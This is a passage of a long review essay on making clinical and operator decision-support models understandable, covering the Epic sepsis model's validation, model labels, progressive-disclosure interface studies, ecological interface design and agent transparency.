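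The performance section is harder to write because a common measure of accuracy, the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is of little use at the bedside. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC doesn't account for how common the condition is, so a nurse can't use it to work out how many alerts will be false. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and the example label includes both measures. Clinicians interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* also preferred familiar terms, such as false positives, to developers' jargon.

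Even a clear label may be hard to check. Sendak and colleagues cite the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who points out that people may be unable to find, understand or assess information that is already public. A nurse can understand that one alert in five is a true case but has to trust the figure. There was also no evidence that the label worked when Duke published it. Researchers had run several randomised trials of "Drug Facts" boxes, which summarise a medicine's benefits and harms, but the label's designers said theirs still needed rigorous testing.

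### The Epic sepsis model

The main objection to this view is that a hospital can receive a tested figure and still be misled. Epic Systems, whose record software more than half of American hospitals use, released a sepsis model in 2018. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model although nobody had published an independent validation, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*.

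In a study published in 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and at the hospital's alert threshold the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case. The alerts identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

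In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains the gap between Epic's results and Michigan's. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply differently, and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and left out alerts that came too late. Singh did not think Epic had done its analysis wrongly, but he considered its definition of little clinical use. Epic criticised the Michigan findings.

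Epic's figure came from a real test, but the test did not measure what a hospital would want to know, and a nurse looking at the score had no way to know this.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that this version combines many decision trees, learns from each hospital's own records and uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that Sepsis-3 had not existed when it developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*).

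*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It outperformed the old version on every measure at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. The new model is more complex, so London might have hoped for this result, but Epic had also changed the definition of sepsis and added local training. To compare the sites, the researchers chose the score threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

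| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Share of patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

London's comparison with drugs fits less well here, because aspirin is the same compound in every hospital, while a sepsis score of 20 is above the cut-off in Michigan and far below it at Emory. The table also supports the warning about the AUC. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a larger share of its alerts are false than in Oregon because fewer of its patients have sepsis.

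The positive predictive value depends on how far ahead staff are looking. In the table, an alert is correct if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. To find patients who will develop it within four hours, staff have to deal with about 69 alerts in Michigan, or 24 at Emory, for each true case. A label that gives only one figure should therefore state the period it covers. The researchers also did not separate emergency departments, ordinary wards and intensive care, so a ward nurse would not know how accurate the model is for patients like hers.

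### What the inputs would have revealed

The first version of Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, so the company could have shown its workings, but it kept them private. One of the model's inputs was whether a patient had received antibiotics. A nurse who saw antibiotics among the reasons for a high score would have realised that the score partly reflected a doctor's suspicion.

The 2021 test showed that the model performed badly, but not how much of its remaining accuracy came from clinicians already suspecting sepsis. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model's first version over three periods, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

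| Scores included | AUC | Positive predictive value | Cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before clinicians had acted, the model performed slightly worse than chance. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, says in *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the team thinks some of the data may reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. Hospitals also have less data about a patient early in a stay, which could explain part of the fall in performance.

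A list of inputs would have given hospitals a reason to run this test years earlier. They could not have learned the result from the list, even with weights, because a weight on antibiotics does not show how often clinicians order them before the alert. The inputs and weights also would not have shown that Epic dated sepsis from the clinician's intervention, since that is a fact about the training data. Hospitals also needed to know how Epic defined its outcome, which a good label could state in a sentence.

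*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), a reply to critics of explanations, argues that explanations are the main tool against loss of control and that clinical validation alone cannot prevent it. The Epic case partly supports this, because the first published test left the role of doctors' orders unclear. But an auditor with access to the inputs could have raised the problem without adding anything to the nurse's screen. Testing can also settle the question once someone knows what to look for. Version 2 still uses data on medicines given, yet Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

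### What hospitals have to do

If users cannot check a model's reasoning, somebody else has to check its results. London wants developers to test a model on varied data, find where it becomes unreliable and keep auditing it after hospitals start using it. Recent evidence on sepsis models suggests that many hospitals fall short of this.

Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2 of Epic's model, but the first external validation across several health systems appeared only in February 2026, more than three years after that version's release. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Existing tests may also be too narrow. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* finds that most studies of these models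 do not validate them comprehensively.

A good test result can also go out of date as the patients change. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital that opened a cancer ward would therefore have reason to test its model again. *Accelerating health system innovation* reports that a committee of administrators, doctors and nurses at Duke monitors Sepsis Watch, and that staff can send written feedback through the application.

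Monitoring is difficult because an alert can change the evidence that researchers later use to judge it. Under Sepsis-3, a case counts only if a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both may turn a doubtful case into an apparent success. Wong and colleagues found no significant rise in recorded sepsis after the new model came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They note, however, that the problem has no standard solution.

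Users also need to know when a patient falls outside the tested range, and a warning on the screen can tell them. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores during the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, because early scores vary too much. In Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria during that hour without a blood count. If the screen showed a low score for them or left them off the list, a nurse could mistake the lack of a reliable prediction for a low risk.

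## The case for a short answer first and detail on request

A nurse who sees a low score for a patient with no blood count also needs to know that the model had too little data. Leaving that out would mislead her, but a screen that gave every such fact for every patient would take too long to read. Progressive disclosure is a compromise that gives a short answer first and the detail on request. The short answer can be the tested result that London would want, and the detail can include some of the model's workings. Rudin would prefer to show all of them, but they may be too complex for that.

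The technique began as a way to simplify software. Designers of the Xerox Star, an early office computer, and of early word processors hid advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer mistakes. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) proposed using the technique for explanations of a model's output.

### Layers, cues and triggers

The default layer is what every user sees, such as the coloured card and score in Sepsis Watch. A cue, often a button or a link, shows that there is more. The trigger that opens the next layer can be a click, a disagreement between user and model, or a case the designer has marked as high risk. The designer also has to order the layers. Springer and Whittaker sketched two sequences, one for a tool that rates the emotion in a piece of writing and one for a model that predicts a patient's risk of disease.

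| | Emotion in writing | Patient's risk |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | A rating for the whole text | A risk score with a short explanation |
| After one request | A sentence on how the tool calculates ratings | The facts that contributed most |
| After two | The few words with the most influence | Similar patients and what happened to them |
| After three | More of the words that counted | A tool for changing the patient's details and seeing the new risk |

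Further presses in the writing tool could show how the developers collected their data. The sequence for patients ends with the what-if tool because it takes the most effort, and a user who has asked three times is probably willing to make it. Muralidhar also recommends small steps in her dissertation, *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design* (2025). She tested prototypes for a text generator with 30 people and for a diagnosis tool with 50, and concluded from their feedback that both the choice and the order of explanations matter.

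The trigger for showing more detail determines who has to notice a problem. If a layer opens only on a click, the user must already suspect that something is missing. The system can instead show the detail automatically, but then the designer has to predict when people will need it. A physician who disagrees with the system may notice the disagreement and click, but software can detect it only if the physician has already entered an answer.

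Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed research mostly on knowledge-based systems, which store expert knowledge and apply it to a case. They concluded that explanations matter when users perceive an anomaly, want to learn, or lack a fact they need for the problem. A button that opens an explanation works well for someone who is puzzled or curious, but less well for someone who doesn't know they lack a fact, like the nurse with the missing blood count. Gregor and Benbasat recommended showing explanations automatically if this is fairly unobtrusive, and otherwise putting them behind a link.

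Software could also try to detect signs of confusion. *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) asked people when they had needed an explanation and what they had been doing at the time. In 30% of the cases where they needed an explanation of how to operate the software, they reported going back and forth between screens. But they reported almost no telltale behaviour when they lacked knowledge of the subject itself. A system that waited for such signs would help a nurse who couldn't find a menu, but probably not one who misunderstood what the score meant.

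Showing detail only some of the time can also annoy people. In *Less or More* (2025), a study of recommendations on very small screens, participants were less satisfied when short structured explanations appeared selectively than when they always appeared. All the explanations helped participants understand the reasons for a recommendation but made them slower to choose one.

### The E-meter experiments

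Springer and Whittaker based their proposal on studies of the E-meter, a working version of the writing tool. As a user typed, a gauge moved towards green for positive emotion or red for negative. The model was a linear regression that added up a weight for each word it recognised. The researchers trained it on 6,249 short entries by 164 people who had rated their own moods. They kept the 600 most predictive words. The model's ratings were off by about 16 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

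Both versions used the same model. One showed only the gauge. The other also coloured each word by its weight, so users could see nearly the whole calculation.

In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 100 people online and excluded 26 because of their written answers. The remaining 74 watched animations of both versions, with Latin filler text, and predicted how accurate each would be. They gave the version with coloured words an average rating of 4.57 and the plain one 4.24, a small but statistically significant difference. Each person then used both versions to write at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience, with half starting on each version.

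The advantage disappeared after participants used both versions. They rated the two about equally for accuracy and trust, and when the researchers asked which they would use again, 37 chose each. The researchers had not asked for a preference at the start, so the result shows that people lost a favourable expectation, but not how many changed their preference.

Thirteen people complained that the coloured words were distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge gave a mistaken reason, that it took the whole passage into account. It added up single words exactly as the other version did. The coloured words also revealed errors that the gauge hid. One participant could not overlook that the tool had marked "isolated", the most negative thought in the text, as unimportant.

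The researchers then interviewed 12 students. Six saw words coloured as they typed, and the other six could reveal the colours afterwards with a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Some wanted to see only the most emotional words. Several objected to the tool marking "I" as slightly negative, although psychologists have linked frequent use of the word to low mood. Four thought the gauge contradicted the colours because they expected it to show the ratio of positive to negative words, but a single strong word such as "angry" could outweigh several mild ones.

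One student asked to press the button again, learned that there was nothing more, and said, "I want bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does." This exchange gave Springer and Whittaker the idea of successive layers. They did not build the full sequence or compare it with a screen that showed everything, so their studies identify problems with showing detail all the time but do not show that layers solve them.

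Their other paper on the E-meter explains why detail helped some people and put others off. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, gave 41 people one version each. They asked how positive each person thought their own writing was and how positive the E-meter had rated it, and used the gap between the answers to measure how far the output had violated expectations. They then fitted an equation to people's ratings of the tool's accuracy:

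perceived accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74 × gap − 1.41 × W + 1.06 × gap × W

W is 1 for people who saw coloured words and 0 for the others. The equation gives these ratings:

| Gap between the user's view and the gauge | Gauge only | Gauge and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

When the gauge's rating matched the user's own, the coloured words lowered its perceived accuracy, because people noticed individual mistakes. One user, for example, wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw that the tool counted "thrilled" as very positive. When the ratings differed by about a point and a half or more, the coloured words raised the gauge's perceived accuracy, because people could see that it was responding to what they wrote, while someone with only the gauge might suspect that it was measuring something else, such as typing speed.

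Springer and Whittaker compare this to conversation, in which people explain themselves when something unexpected happens and seem odd if they do so otherwise. That supports showing the detail when the user and the model disagree. But people generally know their own mood better than a word-counting model does, so when users and the gauge disagreed widely, the gauge was usually wrong, and the coloured words made users more forgiving of it. The experiment was small and measured opinions, not decisions. If detail had the same effect on physicians, it would raise their trust in the model when they had reason to doubt it.

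### When a simplified first layer is unsafe

Springer and Whittaker suggest that users may benefit from simplified feedback at first, even if it hides possible errors, because it lets them form a rough idea of how the system works. Users can correct that idea later if they care enough to look further.

This is reasonable for the E-meter. Its users could compare the rating with their own feelings, and Springer and Whittaker acknowledge that errors had few consequences for them. A nurse can't check a sepsis score that way, and a patient may deteriorate before anyone finds out that the score was wrong. In the paper on expectations, Springer and Whittaker write that designers must draw attention to errors when the consequences are severe, and that doctors perhaps should not simply defer to a system's prediction.

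The safety of the advice also depends on which errors the first layer hides. The colour on "I" bothered users but barely moved the gauge, so hiding it did little harm. Counting "not thrilled" as a positive phrase was more serious because it could turn a negative rating positive. The first version of Epic's sepsis model had a similarly serious problem, the use of antibiotics as an input, which a first layer showing only a score would have concealed.

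Hiding detail can also make a model seem more capable than it is. The people who believed that the plain gauge understood whole passages were satisfied, so they had no reason to press a button. A nurse might also assume that a score took account of how the patient looked that morning. A safer first layer would leave out the calculation but keep any limit that could change what she does next, such as a missing blood count, though choosing which facts to keep is harder than deciding where to put the button.

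### Hospital screens that wait for disagreement

Designers of clinical software already use progressive disclosure. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, collected recurring designs from 43 papers and discussed them with 12 healthcare professionals. In one pattern, "Hiding Explanations by Default", clinicians see the model's output and open the explanation when they want it, typically because they disagree with the output. One tool for pathologists shows the parts of a tumour image that influenced the result on a card that users open as needed. The reasoning is that a clinician's agreement with the model is enough to confirm a decision, so busy clinicians can read explanations only when they disagree.

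Another pattern, "Metadata on Demand", shows technical facts about the model and its data only when the user clicks a button. An orthopaedic surgeon gave a reason to hide them by default when he commented that details of the dataset left him lost in unfamiliar information.

The interviewees also said some information should appear without a click. Three wanted the screen to state where the training data came from, since a model trained at their own hospital might suit their patients better. Three said that in an emergency such as sepsis, a high-risk prediction should appear immediately, even in a system that normally asks clinicians for their own opinion first. Two saw no need to hide saliency maps, which they found easy to read. This last exception is doubtful because an easily read map can still be too crude to validate a decision.

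Sheng and colleagues then asked 14 designers to sketch interfaces using the patterns. Seven used them to simplify their screens, including one who had first shown all the patient's data, the predictions and the supporting evidence together. The designers found the patterns useful, but nobody measured whether clinicians made better decisions with the resulting interfaces.

### "What", "why" and "what if" in security tools

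Security analysts receive large numbers of alerts and must decide quickly on most of them. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) recommends showing them three kinds of information separately. "What" is the model's confidence that an alert is a real threat, "why" is its stated reason, and "what if" is a change that would alter the result. An analyst might learn that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats. Participants in the study were confused when an interface mixed the three kinds together.

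Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested four displays with 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each display. One of the four, the layered display, showed a confidence bar and let users open the reasons beneath it.

| Display | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
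| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| "What if" conditions | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Layered | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

The layered display did significantly better than confidence alone or written reasons alone. Its lead over the "what if" display was not significant, but participants found the layered display less demanding. These results favour giving analysts more than a confidence bar. They don't show that the extra detail should be hidden at first, because no group saw the same material fully expanded. Rajhans treats the recommendations as preliminary because the study had only 24 participants and used simulated alerts.

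### How often people open the detail

The main objection to progressive disclosure is that users who never look past the first layer will treat it as the whole answer. For them, the interface is a black-box display, even though an explanation is available.

Researchers have known for decades that people may leave explanations unopened. Gregor and Benbasat concluded that users will not consult an explanation if getting it takes "too much" effort. A few years earlier, Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, had listed the user's expertise, the type of explanation and agreement with the system as factors that might affect whether people look for one. Neither conclusion gives a rate that a designer could use to estimate how many nurses will press a button to see an explanation.

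Recent research provides little data on how often users open the details. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate explanations, found only one article that measured how participants opened explanations in response to hints. Rajhans recorded every click and describes use of the layered display's toggle as high, but gives no percentage. Forty-two percent of participants said they glanced at the confidence-only display and rarely inspected the details.

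Click counts are also hard to interpret. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) examined usage logs from a tool that helps people look for unfairness in a model. Some participants ignored the details available by hovering or clicking, while others explored every page. The amount of clicking did not correlate with how well they understood the tool, because curious and confused users leave the same record. Participants valued being able to return to an explanation later, which is a reason to keep the cue visible after the first session.

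Even people who want an explanation may not find it. In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?*, Schott, Hienert and Kern (2026) watched seven people use a chatbot that recommended laptops and had a "Why this ranking?" button. Three opened the product comparison by mistake and needed help to find the explanation. The explanation itself caused the most serious problem in the study. It listed "penalties" for each laptop, so a higher number meant a worse match. One participant could not tell why a laptop had a price penalty of 34%. The researchers had asked everyone to explore this feature, so the study can't show how many would have opened it unprompted.

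In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered first, then saw the model's suggestion and, in most groups, an explanation, without having to click for it. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation. The researchers had also hidden an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the answer that contradicted the model. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

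These people were not simply careless, since their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the suggestions, and quick final answers were right at least as often as slow ones. The researchers also admit they hid the instruction too well. Still, if so many people skip text already on the screen, designers should not assume users will read text that takes a click to reach. People who choose to open an explanation may read it more carefully, but this experiment could not test that.

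### When the user and the model make the same mistake

Spillner and colleagues found that people spent about half as long on their final decision when the model agreed with them as when it did not. This supports the assumption behind "Hiding Explanations by Default" that clinicians have little interest in an explanation for something they already believe. The study also shows a weakness in using disagreement as the trigger for an explanation. In every case with the hidden instruction, the model had agreed with the participant's first answer, and agreement doesn't mean that either is right.

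In the experiment, the model was right on 11 of 15 students, and participants working alone were right 65.5% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in roughly 9% of cases. Because there were only two possible answers, the participant and the model would agree whenever both were wrong, so a disagreement trigger would miss about a third of the model's errors. It would miss more if both tended to be wrong about the same students.

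In a hospital, the doctor's mistakes and the model's may be far from independent. Suppose the interface for Epic's first sepsis model had shown its explanation only when a doctor disagreed with the score. A doctor who wrongly suspected sepsis would order antibiotics, the order would help raise the score, and the high score would appear to confirm her suspicion. Because the score matched her suspicion, the explanation would stay hidden, and she would not see antibiotics listed among the model's inputs.

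The interface could avoid this failure by opening the detail whenever important data are missing or the patient differs from those in the tests, whether or not the doctor agrees with the score. This wouldn't ensure that the doctor reads it, since the 87% who missed the hidden instruction had the text open in front of them.

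## The case for showing the controlled system and its limits

Human-factors engineers, who study how people work with machines, argue that operators need to see the plant, airspace or patient they are responsible for, and what the automation is about to do, more than how the algorithm works. They would design a doctor's screen around the patient. An explanation of the algorithm doesn't help a doctor who never reads it, but she still has to look at the patient.

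This view comes largely from control rooms, where automation can change a process without anyone noticing. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) write that automation can cut costs and keep nuclear plants safe only if operators can understand and predict what it does. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* draws lessons for nuclear power from aircraft accidents involving hidden automation.

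### Designing for faults nobody expected

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed a method for designing such displays called ecological interface design, named after ecological psychology, which studies people together with their surroundings. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) focuses mainly on events that neither operators nor designers had anticipated. Practice prepares operators for familiar events, and procedures or automatic controls help with rare ones that designers planned for. When something unplanned happens, operators have to work out a response themselves.

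Rasmussen's laboratory reviewed 29 serious cases at nuclear plants and 100 air accidents, and found that the errors behind them arose when operators met unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated. Designers commonly choose what to display by listing possible faults and deciding what an operator would need to diagnose each one, but this approach cannot cover faults they did not list.

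Vicente and Rasmussen describe a working plant by the relations that hold between its variables, which they call constraints. Some come from physical laws, others from the plant's purpose or the capacity of its equipment. A fault breaks at least one of them. If the display shows every constraint that matters to the plant's goals, and the current value of every variable involved, an operator can in principle detect a fault that nobody has seen before. Vicente and Rasmussen add that the operator may still overlook or misread the information.

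They would also have disagreed with Little about how far a designer can simplify. They cite a principle of control theory that a complex system needs a complex controller. The designer, the machine or the operator has to handle the complexity, and a simpler screen may just leave more of it to the operator.

### The balance in a water tank

Suppose water enters a tank at 5 litres a second and leaves at 3. Water can't vanish, so:

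change in volume = inflow − outflow = 5 − 3 = 2 litres a second

If the tank has a floor area of one square metre, the level should rise by 2 millimetres a second, or 12 centimetres a minute. But after a minute the level sensor shows a rise of only 7.2 centimetres. The tank has apparently gained 72 litres instead of 120. That is 1.2 litres a second instead of 2, so 0.8 litres a second are missing.

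There may be a leak of 0.8 litres a second, the inflow meter may read too high, the outflow meter may read too low, or the level sensor may be wrong. None of the three readings looks alarming alone, and on an ordinary panel the operator would have to subtract outflow from inflow and compare the result with how the level changed over the past minute.

An ecological display can show whether a tank's level is changing as it should, given the inflow and outflow. It could draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below, with a line joining their ends. When the inflow bar is longer, the line slopes to show that the tank should be filling. A second line shows how fast the level is actually rising. The lines match when the tank and its instruments are working, and separate when something is wrong.

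The gap reveals a problem but not its cause. To narrow it down, the operator can close both valves. If the level then falls by 0.8 millimetres a second, the tank is leaking. If the level stays constant, one of the instruments is probably at fault. The accuracy of the instruments also limits what the display can reveal. If each flow meter can be wrong by 0.1 litres a second, the calculated balance can be wrong by 0.2, so a leak of 0.1 may go unnoticed.

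The same display helps an operator judge advice. Suppose the tank holds 900 litres and, at the current rate, will overflow at 1,000 litres in 50 seconds. A computer recommends raising the outflow to 6 litres a second. The volume would then fall by 1 litre a second and reach a safer 600 litres in five minutes, but if nobody closed the valve, the tank would be empty ten minutes after that. The operator can see both the benefit and the danger without knowing any of the computer's rules or weights.

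### Five levels of the same plant

To decide which constraints to show, designers describe the system at several levels, from its purpose down to its parts. Rasmussen called this an abstraction hierarchy. Vicente and Rasmussen use five levels for industrial processes, and the tank can illustrate each one.

| Level | What it describes | In the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Supply 3 litres a second without overflowing or running dry |
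| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value, and the laws they follow | Inflow minus outflow equals the change in volume |
| Generalised function | The basic jobs the system does | Filling, storing and draining |
| Physical function | The components, their capacities and their connections | A pump, two valves and a 1,000-litre tank |
| Physical form | How the components look and where they are | A red outlet valve beside the stairs |

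Each level describes the whole system. The level above gives the reason for something, and the level below gives the means. An operator who asks why the outlet valve is open can move up to draining, then to the mass balance, then to the need to supply water. An operator who wants to stop an overflow can move down from the mass balance to the valve that controls it.

This makes searching faster. Vicente and Rasmussen describe a television technician who first works out that the fault lies in the power supply and then examines only the parts connected to it. They cite studies in which chess players, programmers and nuclear operators also began with the function of a problem and moved towards the details. The layers in progressive disclosure can look similar, but they usually add detail about a model's output, while these levels describe the system the output is about.

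A conventional control panel mostly shows the lower levels, since each instrument measures one component. Operators can read every valve and pump but have to work out the mass balance in their heads.

### Skill, rule and knowledge

The hierarchy determines what to display. To decide how to draw it, Vicente and Rasmussen use Rasmussen's account of three ways people control a system.

Skill-based behaviour is smooth and automatic. An experienced operator steadies a water level by adjusting a valve while watching the bar, much as a driver steers. In rule-based behaviour, a familiar cue leads to a known action, such as opening the drain when the level reaches a red mark. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning from an understanding of the system. The operator needs it when 0.8 litres a second go missing for no obvious reason. This kind of reasoning can deal with new situations but is slow and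 tiring.

Analytical reasoning can also produce very large errors. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. More of those who used arithmetic got the exact answer, but their answers varied more than ten times as much. People judging by eye were rarely exact but always close, whereas a slip in a calculation can make the result wrong by any amount.

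A good display should therefore let operators do most of their work by looking and still support reasoning when they need it. With the lines on the tank, an operator can notice a gap at a glance, treat it as a cue to call a technician, or use its size to work out what has failed.

Vicente and Rasmussen think perception suits control rooms because operators spend years with one display of one plant, but they do not claim that it is always better than analysis. Hospital staff who use many programs, each for a few minutes, have less chance to develop this perceptual skill.

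### Tests on a simulated plant

Vicente built a simulator called DURESS (dual reservoir system simulation) to test the method. Two streams of water feed two reservoirs. The operator has to keep one at 40°C and the other at 20°C, with enough water in both to meet a changing external demand. The controls are six valves, two pumps and two heaters. Their effects are delayed, and they interact, because opening a valve to add water also cools the reservoir. Heating an empty reservoir damages it.

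A conventional display of DURESS is a diagram of the pipes, pumps and tanks with their readings. The ecological version also shows the mass and energy balances of each reservoir. The energy balance includes heat from both the incoming water and the heater.

In *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, Vicente (1991) ran the first test of ecological interface design, asking novices and experts in thermal hydraulics to diagnose faults and recall the state of the plant. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) called the results of an initial evaluation preliminary support for the method.

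In the best-known test, in the mid-1990s, Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente had six people operate a later version of the simulator almost daily for six months. Three used the diagram of components, and three used a display that added the balances. The groups were about equally fast on ordinary tasks on average, but people with only the diagram were less consistent and occasionally took much longer than usual. Those with the balances were better at diagnosing faults.

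The ecological display did not ensure that people understood the plant. Users who thought about what the balances meant could develop a deep knowledge of it, but those who responded only to the shapes on the screen could run the plant well and learn little about how it worked. With three people in each group, one unusually able or careless person could have changed the result. The study's main strength is its length, because a display that confuses people at first may serve them well after long practice.

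Two later experiments examined which part of an ecological display helps. Ham and Yoon compared three displays of a cooling system in a nuclear plant. Operators did significantly better with the one that showed how the plant's functions were connected to its physical laws. Burns varied how close together a display placed related readings. People noticed a faulty sensor fastest when the display did little to combine the readings, but they diagnosed it fastest and most accurately when the display combined them most, even though that display contained no extra data. A designer may therefore need both a simple alarm to get the operator's attention and a combined display to help find the cause.

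### Faulty advice in air traffic control

The operators in these experiments controlled the plant directly and had no computer advice to judge. Researchers at Delft University of Technology used a simulated air traffic control task to test whether an ecological display helps people judge such advice.

A controller has to keep aircraft out of each other's protected zones, which extend 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The Delft display shows a circle containing the headings and speeds available to one aircraft. For each neighbouring aircraft, a triangle marks the combinations that would bring the pair too close together. Any combination outside the triangles is safe, although some may send the aircraft a long way round, and the controller chooses among them.

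The researchers then introduced a fault. The dots on the main screen came from radar, but the triangles depended on positions that the aircraft broadcast. In the fault scenarios, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position, an error that field studies have reported. The lag moved the aircraft's triangle, so some dangerous headings appeared safe. A participant could discover the fault by noticing that the triangle no longer pointed towards the right dot.

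The participants were sixteen students and staff who already knew the display, none of them professional controllers. For eight of them, clicking on a triangle highlighted the aircraft that caused it, and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its triangle. The other eight saw the same triangles but had to match them to aircraft by eye. The experiment therefore tested the links between the levels of the display, and did not compare the display with an ordinary radar screen.

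In each fault scenario, three of the four pieces of advice were wrong. The computer would carry out its advice after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it.

| Measure | Effect of the highlighted links |
|---|---|
| Identifying the faulty aircraft and its error | Significantly better in complex traffic (p = 0.046), with no significant effect in simple traffic |
| Rejecting wrong advice | More rejections, but not significantly |
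| Time to respond | Significantly slower in simple traffic with a fault |
| Reported workload | No significant effect |

The better diagnosis is encouraging, but the evidence for it is weak because the result only just reached statistical significance and was one of many comparisons. Both groups also often accepted wrong advice, and one person in each group accepted all of it.

However, much of this acceptance did not reflect trust. Participants could steer an aircraft themselves only after the computer had given advice about it, and most wanted to steer. Many pressed "accept" just to get control of the aircraft and then changed its course. A researcher who counted only agreement would record this as over-reliance, even though these participants had already decided to replace the advice.

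The links seem to have encouraged this. People who had them inspected more aircraft, although the researchers had expected fewer inspections, and used more speed changes to solve conflicts. The Delft team suggests that the display let them see more solutions than the one the computer offered. Showing every safe option therefore helps people reject bad advice, but it also gives them more reasons to reject good advice.

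The benefit may also depend on continuing to use the display. In *Ecological Approach to Train Air Traffic Control*, 16 students trained with either an ecological display or instructions, and both groups then used a conventional radar screen. The groups' final performance did not differ significantly. The ecological group seemed to think more critically before acting, which delayed them but occasionally helped them solve a new kind of conflict.

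### What the automation will do next

As automation takes over more of the work, operators need to see its plans as well as the system it controls. A view of the tank, for example, does not show that a computer is about to open the drain. Researchers call this visibility "agent transparency", where an agent is a system that can plan or act for itself.

In 2014 Jessie Chen, a researcher at the US Army Research Laboratory, and her colleagues proposed a model with three levels of information about an agent. Level 1 covers the agent's goal, current action and plan. Level 2 adds the reasons for the plan. Level 3 adds the expected outcome and how uncertain it is.

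For the tank, a Level 1 display would show that the computer is about to raise the outflow to 6 litres a second. Level 2 would add that the tank is 50 seconds from overflowing. Level 3 would add that the volume should fall from 900 to 600 litres in about five minutes. If the balance could be wrong by 0.2 litres a second, the volume would fall at between 0.8 and 1.2 litres a second, and the display could give a range of roughly four to six minutes. An operator who saw no change in the level after two minutes would have reason to step in.

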